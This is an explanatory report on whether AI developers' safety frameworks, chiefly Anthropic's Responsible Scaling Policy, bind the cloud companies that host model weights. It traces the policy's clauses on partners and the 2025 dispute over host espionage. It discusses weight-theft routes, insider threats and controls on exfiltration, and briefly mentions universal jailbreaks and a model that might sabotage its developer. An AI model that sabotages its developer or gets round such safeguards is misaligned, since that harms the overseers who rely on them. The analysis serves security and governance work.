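# Do AI developers' safety frameworks bind the cloud companies that host their model weights?

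## How a promise about model weights can reach another company's data centre

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, consists mostly of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and the developer then stores them in files that can run to terabytes. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and without the developer knowing.

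The companies that train the most capable models have published promises about how well they will guard the models' weights. But many of these weights are stored in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a growing list of smaller firms, some of which build competing models. A cloud host is a company that owns or runs the machines that hold another company's weights. The host did not write the developer's promise, and it is not clear whom the promise binds once the weights are on the host's machines.

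### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), is the standard account of the problem and draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. It argues that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the data and expertise. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs. He still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These prices are for 2023 models, but the argument depends on the gap between them.

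Leaked model weights pose a safety risk as well as a financial one. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, its developer can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. None of these safeguards works on a copy in someone else's hands, and nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. Its examples are a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak.

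Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion study on training methods and design know-how, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of this knowledge away. Weights can run to terabytes, which nobody can memorise. But they are useful only when loaded onto machines, often thousands of them, and each new location is another place to steal from. Securing one copy does not protect the others, and RAND's list of attack routes includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data".

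### The frameworks, and a scale for security

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. The developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model gets close to having them. Some safeguards restrict how the model can be used, such as by blocking certain requests, while others protect its weights from theft. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and by the time of its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework. All of the frameworks except that of the Korean company Naver include measures to secure weights. The twelve companies include Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, as developers of their own models.

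A promise to secure model weights is weak unless the developer specifies which attackers it covers. RAND defined five security levels, ranked by the strongest attacker a system could be expected to stop.

| Level | What the system can do | Attackers RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
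| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

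The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the measures of SL1 and SL2. RAND offered them as guidance and said they are not a compliance regime. It also thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres meant to reach SL5, so RAND's terms are still in use.

For weights on another company's machines, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. The SL3 threat model includes insiders, people with authorised access. SL2 leaves them out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL2 a developer reviews its vendors' security, while at SL3 the security of its supply chain has to be commensurate with its own. A developer could therefore hardly claim SL3 for weights hosted by a cloud company without knowing a good deal about that company's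 security. But RAND wrote its measures for AI developers, not for cloud companies.

### How weights end up on a partner's machines

The plainest arrangement is rent. A developer takes a large block of chips in another company's building, often for years, and uses it to train models or to answer users' requests. The landlord owns the hardware, employs the guards and technicians, and usually runs the low-level software that starts and manages the machines. The developer runs what sits on top, including the training code and the program that loads the weights. It can also encrypt the stored files and keep the key. But ordinary chips cannot compute on encrypted numbers, so while the model is running its weights lie readable in the memory of a machine that somebody else can open. (Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even in use, is the proposed remedy.)

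A large cloud company may well guard a building better than a young AI company would, so renting is not always the riskier choice. RAND observed that organisations gain a variety of protections by using modern cloud providers, and a speaker in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. But much depends on the provider. In August 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, described a six-year agreement with Volta, a firm that had only just launched. The same month, Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, covered another six-year deal, reportedly worth $45 billion, for 460 megawatts of capacity at a campus of the cloud company Nscale. A company as new as Volta has no security record to inspect, so the developer has to find out in some other way whether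 it is secure.

The host has a larger role when it offers the developer's model to its own customers through a marketplace, alongside models from other developers. On Amazon Bedrock, the marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS operates the software that loads the weights and produces the answers (the inference stack). AWS also tells customers that it processes their data itself and does not share it with Anthropic. AWS therefore controls the hardware and the serving software, and its systems must be able to decrypt the weights to use them, whoever formally owns the encryption key.

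A customer may not notice the difference between this and a second product, the Claude Platform on AWS, because Amazon also provides the login and the bill for that one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the second product and processes the data outside AWS's boundary. Google Cloud has had a similar pair of products since 22 October 2026, as Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) explains. In both pairs, "operated by Anthropic" identifies who runs the software, but the machines may still belong to another company, since Anthropic rents much of its computing power.

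OpenAI's arrangement with Google is harder to classify. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI's models run on dedicated Google infrastructure behind isolated gateways. Google lists confidential computing as "coming soon". Neither company has published who operates the serving software from day to day, so outsiders cannot tell whose engineers can reach the weights.

The developer has the least control when the customer runs the model on its own premises. RAND treats this on-premises deployment as a separate environment, in which another organisation runs the model independently. Google sells a version of its cloud as a managed appliance for the customer's own building, and TechTarget reported in April 2025 that it would carry Gemini. The latest air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, brings Gemini to organisations that are not allowed to send their data to a cloud, according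 to Google Cloud's *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October*. Google supplies the software, but the customer controls physical access to the machine. The isolation that protects the customer's data presumably also stops Google from monitoring the machine remotely, and any key that unlocks the weights has to work on site. A device maker that ran a developer's model in its own data centres would be in much the same position as this customer, but with more machines and staff.

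### Who hosts whom in late 2026

A few years ago, OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's machines and Google's ran on its own. Changes to the Microsoft partnership then allowed OpenAI to offer its models on other clouds. Fried (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that OpenAI now reaches customers of all three big American cloud providers, some of which are among its fiercest rivals. OpenAI (2026) said on 1 December that its models had been running on Amazon Bedrock for less than six months. OpenAI still describes Microsoft as its primary cloud partner.

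Anthropic has spread its computing even more widely. It committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a chronology of the company's announcements. By June 2026, AlgeriaTech reported, Claude was running on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* lists SpaceX among the newer suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share offering.

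| Host | Whose weights | Arrangement | Does the host build rival models? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both developers' models on Bedrock | Yes | AWS; OpenAI |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic, OpenAI | Claude in two versions, one run by Anthropic; OpenAI's models in private preview from 21 October 2026, with general release planned within weeks | Yes | OpenAI; Digital Matters |
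| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI's primary cloud partner; Anthropic's commitment of November 2025 | Yes | Digital Matters; AllMind |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Computing deal, from press reports | Yes, through xAI | The Information |
| Nscale, Volta | Anthropic | Six-year capacity deals, from press reports | Not known to | Kobie; Stanciuc |
| Customers of Google's air-gapped cloud | Google | Gemini on the customer's premises | Depends on the customer | Google Cloud |

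The rows for SpaceX, Nscale and Volta are less certain than the others because a capacity deal shows only that a developer intends to use the machines. It may be months before the developer puts any weights on them.

The table has a column on rivals because a competitor that hosts the weights has a reason to look at them that other hosts lack. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2026) that Amazon is losing the race among frontier developers and so would not be hurt much if the leader had a setback. That business incentive explains why a developer might want more than goodwill from its host, but Hinchcliffe's remark is not evidence that anyone at Amazon has mishandled Claude's weights.

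### Whose promise, whose obligation

A safety framework is one company's statement about its own conduct. Amazon is not a party to Anthropic's policy, and Google is not a party to OpenAI's, so these cloud companies have to meet the requirements in those frameworks only if a contract or a law obliges them to.

A developer's framework still applies to the developer after the weights move to a host. Suppose a developer promises to protect its best model against criminal gangs and insiders, then places a copy with a host whose technicians can plug a drive into the server unobserved, and one of them steals the weights. The technician has very likely broken the law, and the host may have broken its contract, if the contract covers this. But the host has not violated the framework, because it never agreed to follow it. The developer violated the framework before the theft, when it placed the copy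 somewhere without the promised level of protection.

A developer's promise about its model weights affects the host's data centre through what the developer does. The developer can choose a host with strong security or refuse one with weak security, send inspectors, put security terms into the contract, encrypt the weights so that the host cannot read them, or remove them from the host. All of these steps take money or time, and some need the consent of the host, a much larger company. A law can increase the consequences of breaking the promise while leaving the duty with the developer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a passage of California's Senate Bill 53 that requires a "large frontier developer" to comply with the framework it publishes. Renting out machines does not by itself make a host such a developer.

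There is also an easy way out. A developer can word its framework so that it covers only the developer's own systems. Then it breaks no promise by using a weak host, and nobody is bound at all. For that reason the exact wording matters, and four questions need an answer in every case:

1. Does the text cover the weights wherever they sit? A promise about "our systems" could stop at the landlord's door. A promise about "the weights" travels with them.
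2. Does it require anything of the host? A developer might commit to an audit or to minimum contract terms, or it might only say that it expects its partners to be careful.
3. Do the host's own people count as possible attackers? RAND's insiders are mostly the developer's employees. An engineer at the host with administrator rights may have just as much access and works for somebody else, possibly a competitor. If the developer leaves such people out, its promise to resist insiders omits some of those closest to the machine.
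4. What happens if the host falls short? The developer could commit to moving the weights, suspending the model or telling the public. If it commits to none of these, it can discover a failing and carry on as before.

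## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its clause on third-party environments

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version took effect in September 2023, and there had been nine versions by July 2026. Anthropic built the early versions around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. ASL-3 included a Deployment Standard to protect against misuse of the model and a Security Standard to protect against theft of its weights.

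Anthropic's promises about other companies' systems shrank over those nine versions. In 2023 it promised to bind its partners by contract. From October 2024 it promised to document how its models would stay protected on a partner's systems. Since February 2026 the policy has contained neither promise, and the only duty that still mentions partners is to review major contracts.

### A promise to bind partners by contract

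Anthropic's firmest promise, in version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic 2023), concerned "distribution partners", meaning companies that use or license its models and so bring them to more customers. Anthropic promised to check each distribution contract against its safety levels and to include some mechanism for holding the partner to safeguards, such as security, equal or close to its own. Lawyers call a term like this, which passes a company's own duty on to the other party, a flow-down clause. The promise applied at every safety level, so it covered the models Anthropic was already selling.

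The word "similar" in the clause is open to interpretation, and Anthropic did not say what it would do if a partner broke the terms. The clause also covered only companies that distribute Claude, as Amazon does when it sells access through Bedrock, and not those that only rent out chips for training. Those companies fell under a weaker commitment in an appendix, where Anthropic said it would regularly review its vendors' and suppliers' security to make sure they met unspecified "security standards".

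The same appendix previewed the ASL-3 measures, and one of them fits badly with a cloud marketplace. Anthropic wanted its software to restrict third-party services from reaching the weights directly. On Bedrock, Amazon's own software loads the weights. Anthropic would have had to read "third-party services" as excluding its host, or change how the marketplace worked, but it never had to choose, because it applied ASL-3 to no model while version 1.0 was in force. (For ASL-4, which it had only sketched, Anthropic listed confidential computing as a possible measure.)

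### A duty to document

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, replaces the contract mechanism with a short clause titled "Third-party environments". The clause requires Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even on the systems of a partner that "may have a different set of safeguards". It appears in both the Deployment Standard and the Security Standard, and its wording is the same in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025).

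Before releasing a model that needed ASL-3 protection, Anthropic had to compile a Safeguards Report in which it argued that its measures met the standard. For the Security Standard, the report had to cover the likely attackers and their routes of attack, the controls against them, and plans for audits. If the model also ran on a partner's machines, Anthropic had to explain in the report how it would meet those criteria there. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. They then had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

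So the clause required Anthropic to document something but did not require the host to do anything. Suppose a host's technicians can open the servers that run Claude. Anthropic could persuade the host to send technicians only in pairs, find a way to encrypt the weights while they are in use so that opening a server would not expose them, or argue in its report that the host's existing guards and cameras are enough. Anthropic could document any of these, but only the rule about pairs would change how the host behaves.

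The clause still had some force. The model had to meet the same criteria wherever Anthropic deployed it, even if a partner's own safeguards were weaker. If Anthropic could not show that the model met them, it had promised to restrict the model. It could start with interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network that met the standard. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely, but in principle a host with poor enough security could have lost access to Claude. The weakness is that Anthropic would also have lost the revenue, and its own executives decided whether it had shown that the model met the criteria.

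The clause's wording raises two problems. First, it covers models "deployed" in a partner's environment, but a model still in training on rented chips also has weights worth stealing. Anthropic described its security standards as covering the whole life of a model, so it would probably have accepted that a rented training cluster counts, but the wording leaves this unclear. Second, some of the "criteria above" do not suit a host. One is that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees should work on security, which makes sense for an AI developer but very little sense for Amazon, most of whose staff have nothing to do with data centres. Anthropic had to adapt the criteria before it could apply them to other companies.

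Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but limited the review to procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the document about its partners, but was not asked to assess whether the partners' data centres were secure.

The clause also applied for only about nine months. It covered only models that needed ASL-3 protection, and Anthropic released the first model under ASL-3 in May 2025. Until then, the policy's only protections for weights on a partner's machines were contract reviews and regular vendor reviews. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026.

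### The complaint that the standard was too vague

Version 2.0 replaced lists of controls with a description of the result Anthropic wanted. Critics complained in 2024 that the new standard was too vague, and comparing the two texts shows why. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to keeping sensitive weights in central, restricted storage, allowing access to them only through managed interfaces, and tracking all the software it used in development. In 2024 it committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and named the kinds of measures it expected to use, such as encryption, physical security and cloud security. An inspector can check whether people download weights directly, but it is much harder to check whether a company is highly protected, or to say what would count as falling short.

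Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that specifying the overall standard instead of particular safeguards would let it adapt the safeguards as it came to understand the risks better. It also drew on a review of its first year under the policy, which had found a few cases in which it missed the letter of its own rules. For instance, it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. All the lapses it listed concerned testing, so they are reasonable evidence about rules for testing models but do not show that exact rules for guarding weights had caused any trouble.

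There is a better argument for outcome-based wording where hosts are concerned. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their clouds in different ways, and a list of controls written for Anthropic's laptops and code repositories would fit none of them. If Anthropic asks for a result, each host can reach it by its own means. The difficulty is that somebody then has to decide whether two different sets of safeguards are equally good, and under the policy that was Anthropic. (The lists of 2023 were not very exact either. Anthropic called them a high-level summary and promised to publish fuller ones.)

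Anthropic still published detailed security plans when version 2.0 of the policy took effect in 2024, but it now described them as non-binding. The plans for ASL-3 security had seventeen headings, including one on cloud security. That heading dealt with misconfiguration, which is a mistake by the cloud customer, such as leaving a storage folder open to the internet. None of the seventeen dealt with what the cloud provider's staff can access.

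### What Anthropic said its partners must do

Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, since it had not established that the model needed them. Its public account, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), includes a table that matches each criterion of the Security Standard with the measures meant to satisfy it. For third-party environments, Anthropic wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", and it gave nine examples:

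- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- access according to a person's role
- integrity verification, which detects tampering
- logical separation, which keeps systems apart in software
- protections against insider threats
- audit logs
- penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in
- approval controls for access to model deployments

The table states a duty of the partner, which goes much further than the clause it was meant to satisfy. That clause only obliged Anthropic to explain itself. Anthropic has no authority over Amazon or Google, so the "must" presumably rests on its contracts with them. The report identifies neither the partners nor the contract terms. Anthropic also did not explain who checks that a partner's controls are equivalent, or what it would do if they were not.

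Anthropic's own new controls suggest how demanding "equivalent" could be. The one Anthropic thought most unusual limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, this gives a security team time to notice a theft and stop it. At ten megabytes a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take more than a day. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. A cloud company would find it hard to apply such limits across its whole network, because its business is moving large amounts of data for customers, but it might be able to apply them to the machines that hold Claude.

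Anthropic employees who need access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The partners' "access approval controls" appear to be the equivalent. The nine examples for partners include neither a limit on outgoing data nor any physical security measure, although the host controls the building. This omission may mean little, since Anthropic presented them as examples and not as a full list.

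The Deployment Standard had its own row for partners, which was more specific about what stays the same across environments. Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and its rules about which customers may have exemptions work consistently in every environment. Its later monitoring of conversations also covers all environments, with "some technical implementation differences". Anthropic can build most of these measures into the product it delivers, but it cannot secure a partner's buildings that way, which is probably why the security row is the one that contains requirements for the partner.

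Anthropic's list of threats includes attacks on cloud infrastructure providers as a kind of supply chain attack, in which a thief reaches a target through a company the target relies on. In that scenario, the host is a victim. A separate question, whether the host's own employees could be the thieves, became the subject of a public dispute later in 2025.

### The clause disappears

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February edition, is a complete rewrite that no longer contains the clause on third-party environments. The clause is also absent from version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July and uses "third-party" only for such things as outside reviewers and software. The changelog does not list the removal. For version 3.0, it refers readers to a separate post, in which Anthropic (2026) said it aimed to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions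 more transparent and accountable. The entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 cover other subjects.

| Anthropic's commitment | 1.0 (2023) | 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | 3.0 and 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts must bind partners to similar safety measures | Yes, for distribution partners | No | No |
| Document how models meet the standard on a partner's systems | No | Yes, for models needing ASL-3 | No |
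| Review vendors' security regularly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check contracts against the policy | Distribution contracts | Major contracts, "i.e." deployment partnerships | Major contracts, "e.g." deployment partnerships |
| Fixed step if Anthropic cannot protect the weights as required | Pause training | Isolate the weights; as a last resort, delete them | None, except in certain scenarios involving competitors |

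Anthropic removed the clause along with the whole structure it belonged to, including the standards with numbered criteria and the Safeguards Reports, and did not single out hosts. Taking its 2024 reasoning a step further, it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

The other reason was competition. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In a footnote, it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In 2026 it argued that this promise could make the world less safe, because if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. So Anthropic split its commitments into two columns,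 one for its plans as a company, which it expects to achieve regardless of its competitors, and one for industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists recommendations for the industry and commitments for the company in separate columns, and the recommendations would require more of cloud hosts. Where AI systems could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, the industry column recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by state-sponsored groups. If a developer applied that standard to every copy of its weights, its hosts would have to be nearly as hard to break into as its own systems, or unable to read the weights at all. In the company column, Anthropic does not promise that level of security for the same threshold, only protections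 at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed mainly against attackers without a state behind them.

### Whether the ASL-3 pledge still reaches partners

In the company column, Anthropic pledges to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which might preserve some of what the clause did. Anthropic may change the specifics, but it says it will keep measures that are at least as robust and publish updates. The words "ASL-3 protections" in the policy link to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement.

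A reader could argue from this that the duty on partners still applies. Anthropic listed equivalent controls at third-party partners among its measures when it introduced the ASL-3 protections. If it let a partner drop those controls without replacing them, its protections would be weaker than before, and it would have broken the pledge. This seems the natural reading, because protections limited to Anthropic's own systems would leave out many of the machines that run Claude.

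But the pledge is a weak basis for a duty. It lists the protections against misuse individually, but describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and doesn't mention partners. A footnote describes the company column as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, not a source of "separate or additional plans". The rest of the policy has no section on ASL-3 security for the overview to summarise, so its content has to come from the other documents. "Equally robust" is also a judgement about the protections as a whole, so Anthropic could decide that better encryption made up for weaker guarantees from a host. That might be correct, but the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to explain its reasoning for each partner's environment.

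### The duty to review contracts

Both rewrites of the policy kept some form of the duty to review contracts. The 2023 version required Anthropic to check that a distribution contract was compatible with its safety levels and that it bound the partner. From version 2.0 onwards, the policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts "for consistency with this policy", but it does not require the contracts to include any particular term.

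By contrast, a small wording change in 2026 may have widened the officer's duty. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 have "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)", so the duty covered only deployment partnerships. From version 3.0 the abbreviation is "e.g.", which makes deployment partnerships one example among others. Read literally, the new wording could extend the duty to a six-year lease of computing capacity from a company such as Nscale or Volta, which the older wording arguably left out. The change may have been only an editorial correction, and the changelog does not mention it.

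The wider duty may still achieve less than the old one, because its effect depends on the rest of the policy. While the clause on third-party environments was in force, a hosting contract that left Anthropic unable to show how its weights would meet ASL-3 was plainly inconsistent with the policy. Under version 3.4, the officer has to work from the ASL-3 pledge and Anthropic's other documents, and also makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means. Depending on how much they care about hosts, the officer could use the duty to insist on strong terms or approve a weak contract without contradicting any sentence about partners.

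### Hosts that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of Anthropic's largest hosts, also develop their own models. One passage in the industry column is therefore relevant to them, though Anthropic wrote it about AI developers in general. For models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers defend the weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. It adds that companies bound by such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights.

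The reasoning depends on the policy's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes rather than protect trade secrets. If Google had to follow the same strict safety rules as Anthropic, a copy of Claude in Google's hands would hurt Anthropic's business without making a biological attack much more likely. A developer could then spend its security budget on defending against states and criminals instead of the cloud company that hosts its models.

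The argument has two gaps when applied to hosts. First, a regime binds a company, but the person who copies the weights may be an employee acting alone or under pressure from a foreign government, and Google's good standing would not remove that risk. Second, a regime for AI developers would not automatically include hosts that develop no models. As the recommendation is worded, Google might no longer count as a threat while a small data-centre firm still would. The exemption is hypothetical for now because it depends on a credible regime, which Anthropic describes as still to be built.

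Competition could also make the terms for hosts stricter. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor that introduces a clearly better protection, provided that Anthropic could do the same at a comparable cost. OpenAI now has models on the same three big clouds. If OpenAI obtained the right to inspect those data centres, Anthropic would struggle to argue that it could not get the same right. It would have to try, although it would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

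### The documents around the policy

With the clause gone, any specific promise about hosts has to come from the documents that now accompany the policy. Anthropic has given the three main documents different weight.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic publishes it in redacted form and describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The policy describes the security moonshots as a search for unconventional ways to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers. If the Roadmap included a goal about hosts, the public would know what Anthropic was aiming for, and Anthropic would have to report missing that goal in a later Risk Report.

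Risk Reports come out every three to six months. For each model they cover, Anthropic has to describe the security measures in place and discuss how well they work. It promises to keep its practices in line with that description or to report noteworthy changes. So if a Risk Report describes controls at a cloud partner, Anthropic can let them lapse only if it reports the change and makes "a strong attempt" to ensure that any lasting change does not significantly raise the risk.

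The policy also gives Anthropic clear grounds to redact details of its hosting arrangements. Anthropic can withhold material because of contractual obligations to third parties, and can use redactions to protect details about the organisations it works with. A host that wants to keep its security arrangements secret can therefore ask for a confidentiality clause, which Anthropic can cite as a reason not to publish. Under version 3.4, the public gets slightly more information, since Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction exists and should try to give a brief reason. The same version narrowed access inside the company. Anthropic previously had to share the full text with all staff with regular clearance, and now has to share it with at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers, when there are any, see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold to obey legal prohibitions or preserve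 its legal rights. The policy leaves open whether a confidentiality clause in a hosting contract counts as a legal prohibition.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two months before the clause disappeared, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and other rules. The framework covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A regulator might therefore be able to use a commitment about hosts if it were in the compliance framework, while the same commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy would depend mainly on Anthropic's own governance and on public pressure.

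The closest remaining equivalent of the 2023 promise is on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. Anthropic states there that vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure must accept additional security terms in their contracts. They must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. On a plain reading, this covers any company that holds Claude's weights, including those that rent infrastructure to Anthropic, which the 2023 promise left out. But the terms are general, and a large cloud company probably meets them already with the certificates it shows all its customers. Those certificates are evidence of a competent security programme, but they do not establish that the company protects Claude's weights as well as Anthropic has promised to.

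## The 2025 dispute over whether Anthropic was keeping its security promise

On 18 November 2025, about six months after Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 Security Standard, Oliver Habryka posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on LessWrong, the online forum he runs. He argued that Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host Claude's weights, could copy them if their executives wanted them to, and that Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to be protected against this. Two Anthropic employees replied on the forum. The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's promise covered the people who work in the three companies' data centres, but neither claimed that the companies themselves had promised the public anything.

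### The attackers in and out of scope

The disputed wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic promised that the weights of an ASL-3 model would be highly protected against most attackers, and it listed which ones it meant.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations | Yes |
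| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop new attacks using zero-days | No |
| "Internal employees" without access to systems that process weights ("basic" insider risk) | Yes |
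| Insiders who have such access or can request it ("sophisticated" insider risk), and insiders working for a state | No |

A zero-day is a software flaw the software's maker does not know about yet, so no fix exists. Anthropic left out the strongest states and private groups because it expected its tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" here depends on their access to the systems that process the weights, not on their skill. An Anthropic recruiter has no such access and is therefore a basic insider, even if they are a brilliant hacker. A junior engineer who can request an hour on those systems is a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic did not promise to stop that engineer.

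Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The timing looks bad because a company that finds it cannot meet a standard has a motive to lower it, but it does not prove that Anthropic had found it could not meet this one.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried about many people getting access to a model without effective safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It therefore thought the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those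 models, Anthropic mainly worried that the model itself might sabotage the company.

This reasoning fits some thieves better than others. A rival company that stole Claude would probably keep it to itself, so few people would gain access to a model without safeguards, but a disgruntled engineer might put the weights online, where anyone could download them. The exclusion also leaves Anthropic's promise about criminal gangs, which stayed in scope, unclear. Gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, and if that employee has access to the weights, it is unclear whether Anthropic has promised to stop the gang or may treat the theft as an insider's. RAND's SL3 covers both industrial spies and insiders, so from May 2025 ASL-3 required less than SL3.

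### Habryka's argument

Habryka argued in five steps:

1. Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at the companies that host its weights.
2. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its espionage team to get the weights, the team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines.
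4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore exposed to a group it promised to be protected against, and is probably in violation of its policy.

The text does contain the promise in the first step, although the word "most" leaves Anthropic some room. Anthropic could say that a standard covering most attackers allows exceptions for a few espionage teams with unusual advantages. That would be a strained defence, because Anthropic listed espionage teams as a group without qualification, and the teams it would exclude work for companies with an unusually strong motive to steal the weights. For comparison, Habryka asked what Toyota would do with Claude's weights.

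Habryka inferred the location of the weights from the regions where Amazon and Google sell Claude, and from the news that Microsoft would sell it too. This evidence is indirect, because a cloud company can accept a request in one region and process it in another. But this step of his argument is sound, because he needs only one suitable data centre, and a model that Amazon serves through Bedrock has to run on Amazon's machines somewhere.

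The other two steps concern security that outsiders cannot see. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings, or records that the host could not alter showing who had touched the machines. Even if it did, he doubted that Anthropic could check that they showed the right machines. He argued that a team could extract the weights because it is generally hard to protect a computer from somebody with unlimited physical access. He also cited an Anthropic paper on how to run models so that a host could not read them. Most of the paper's measures were not standard practice, and Habryka took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts had not adopted them all.

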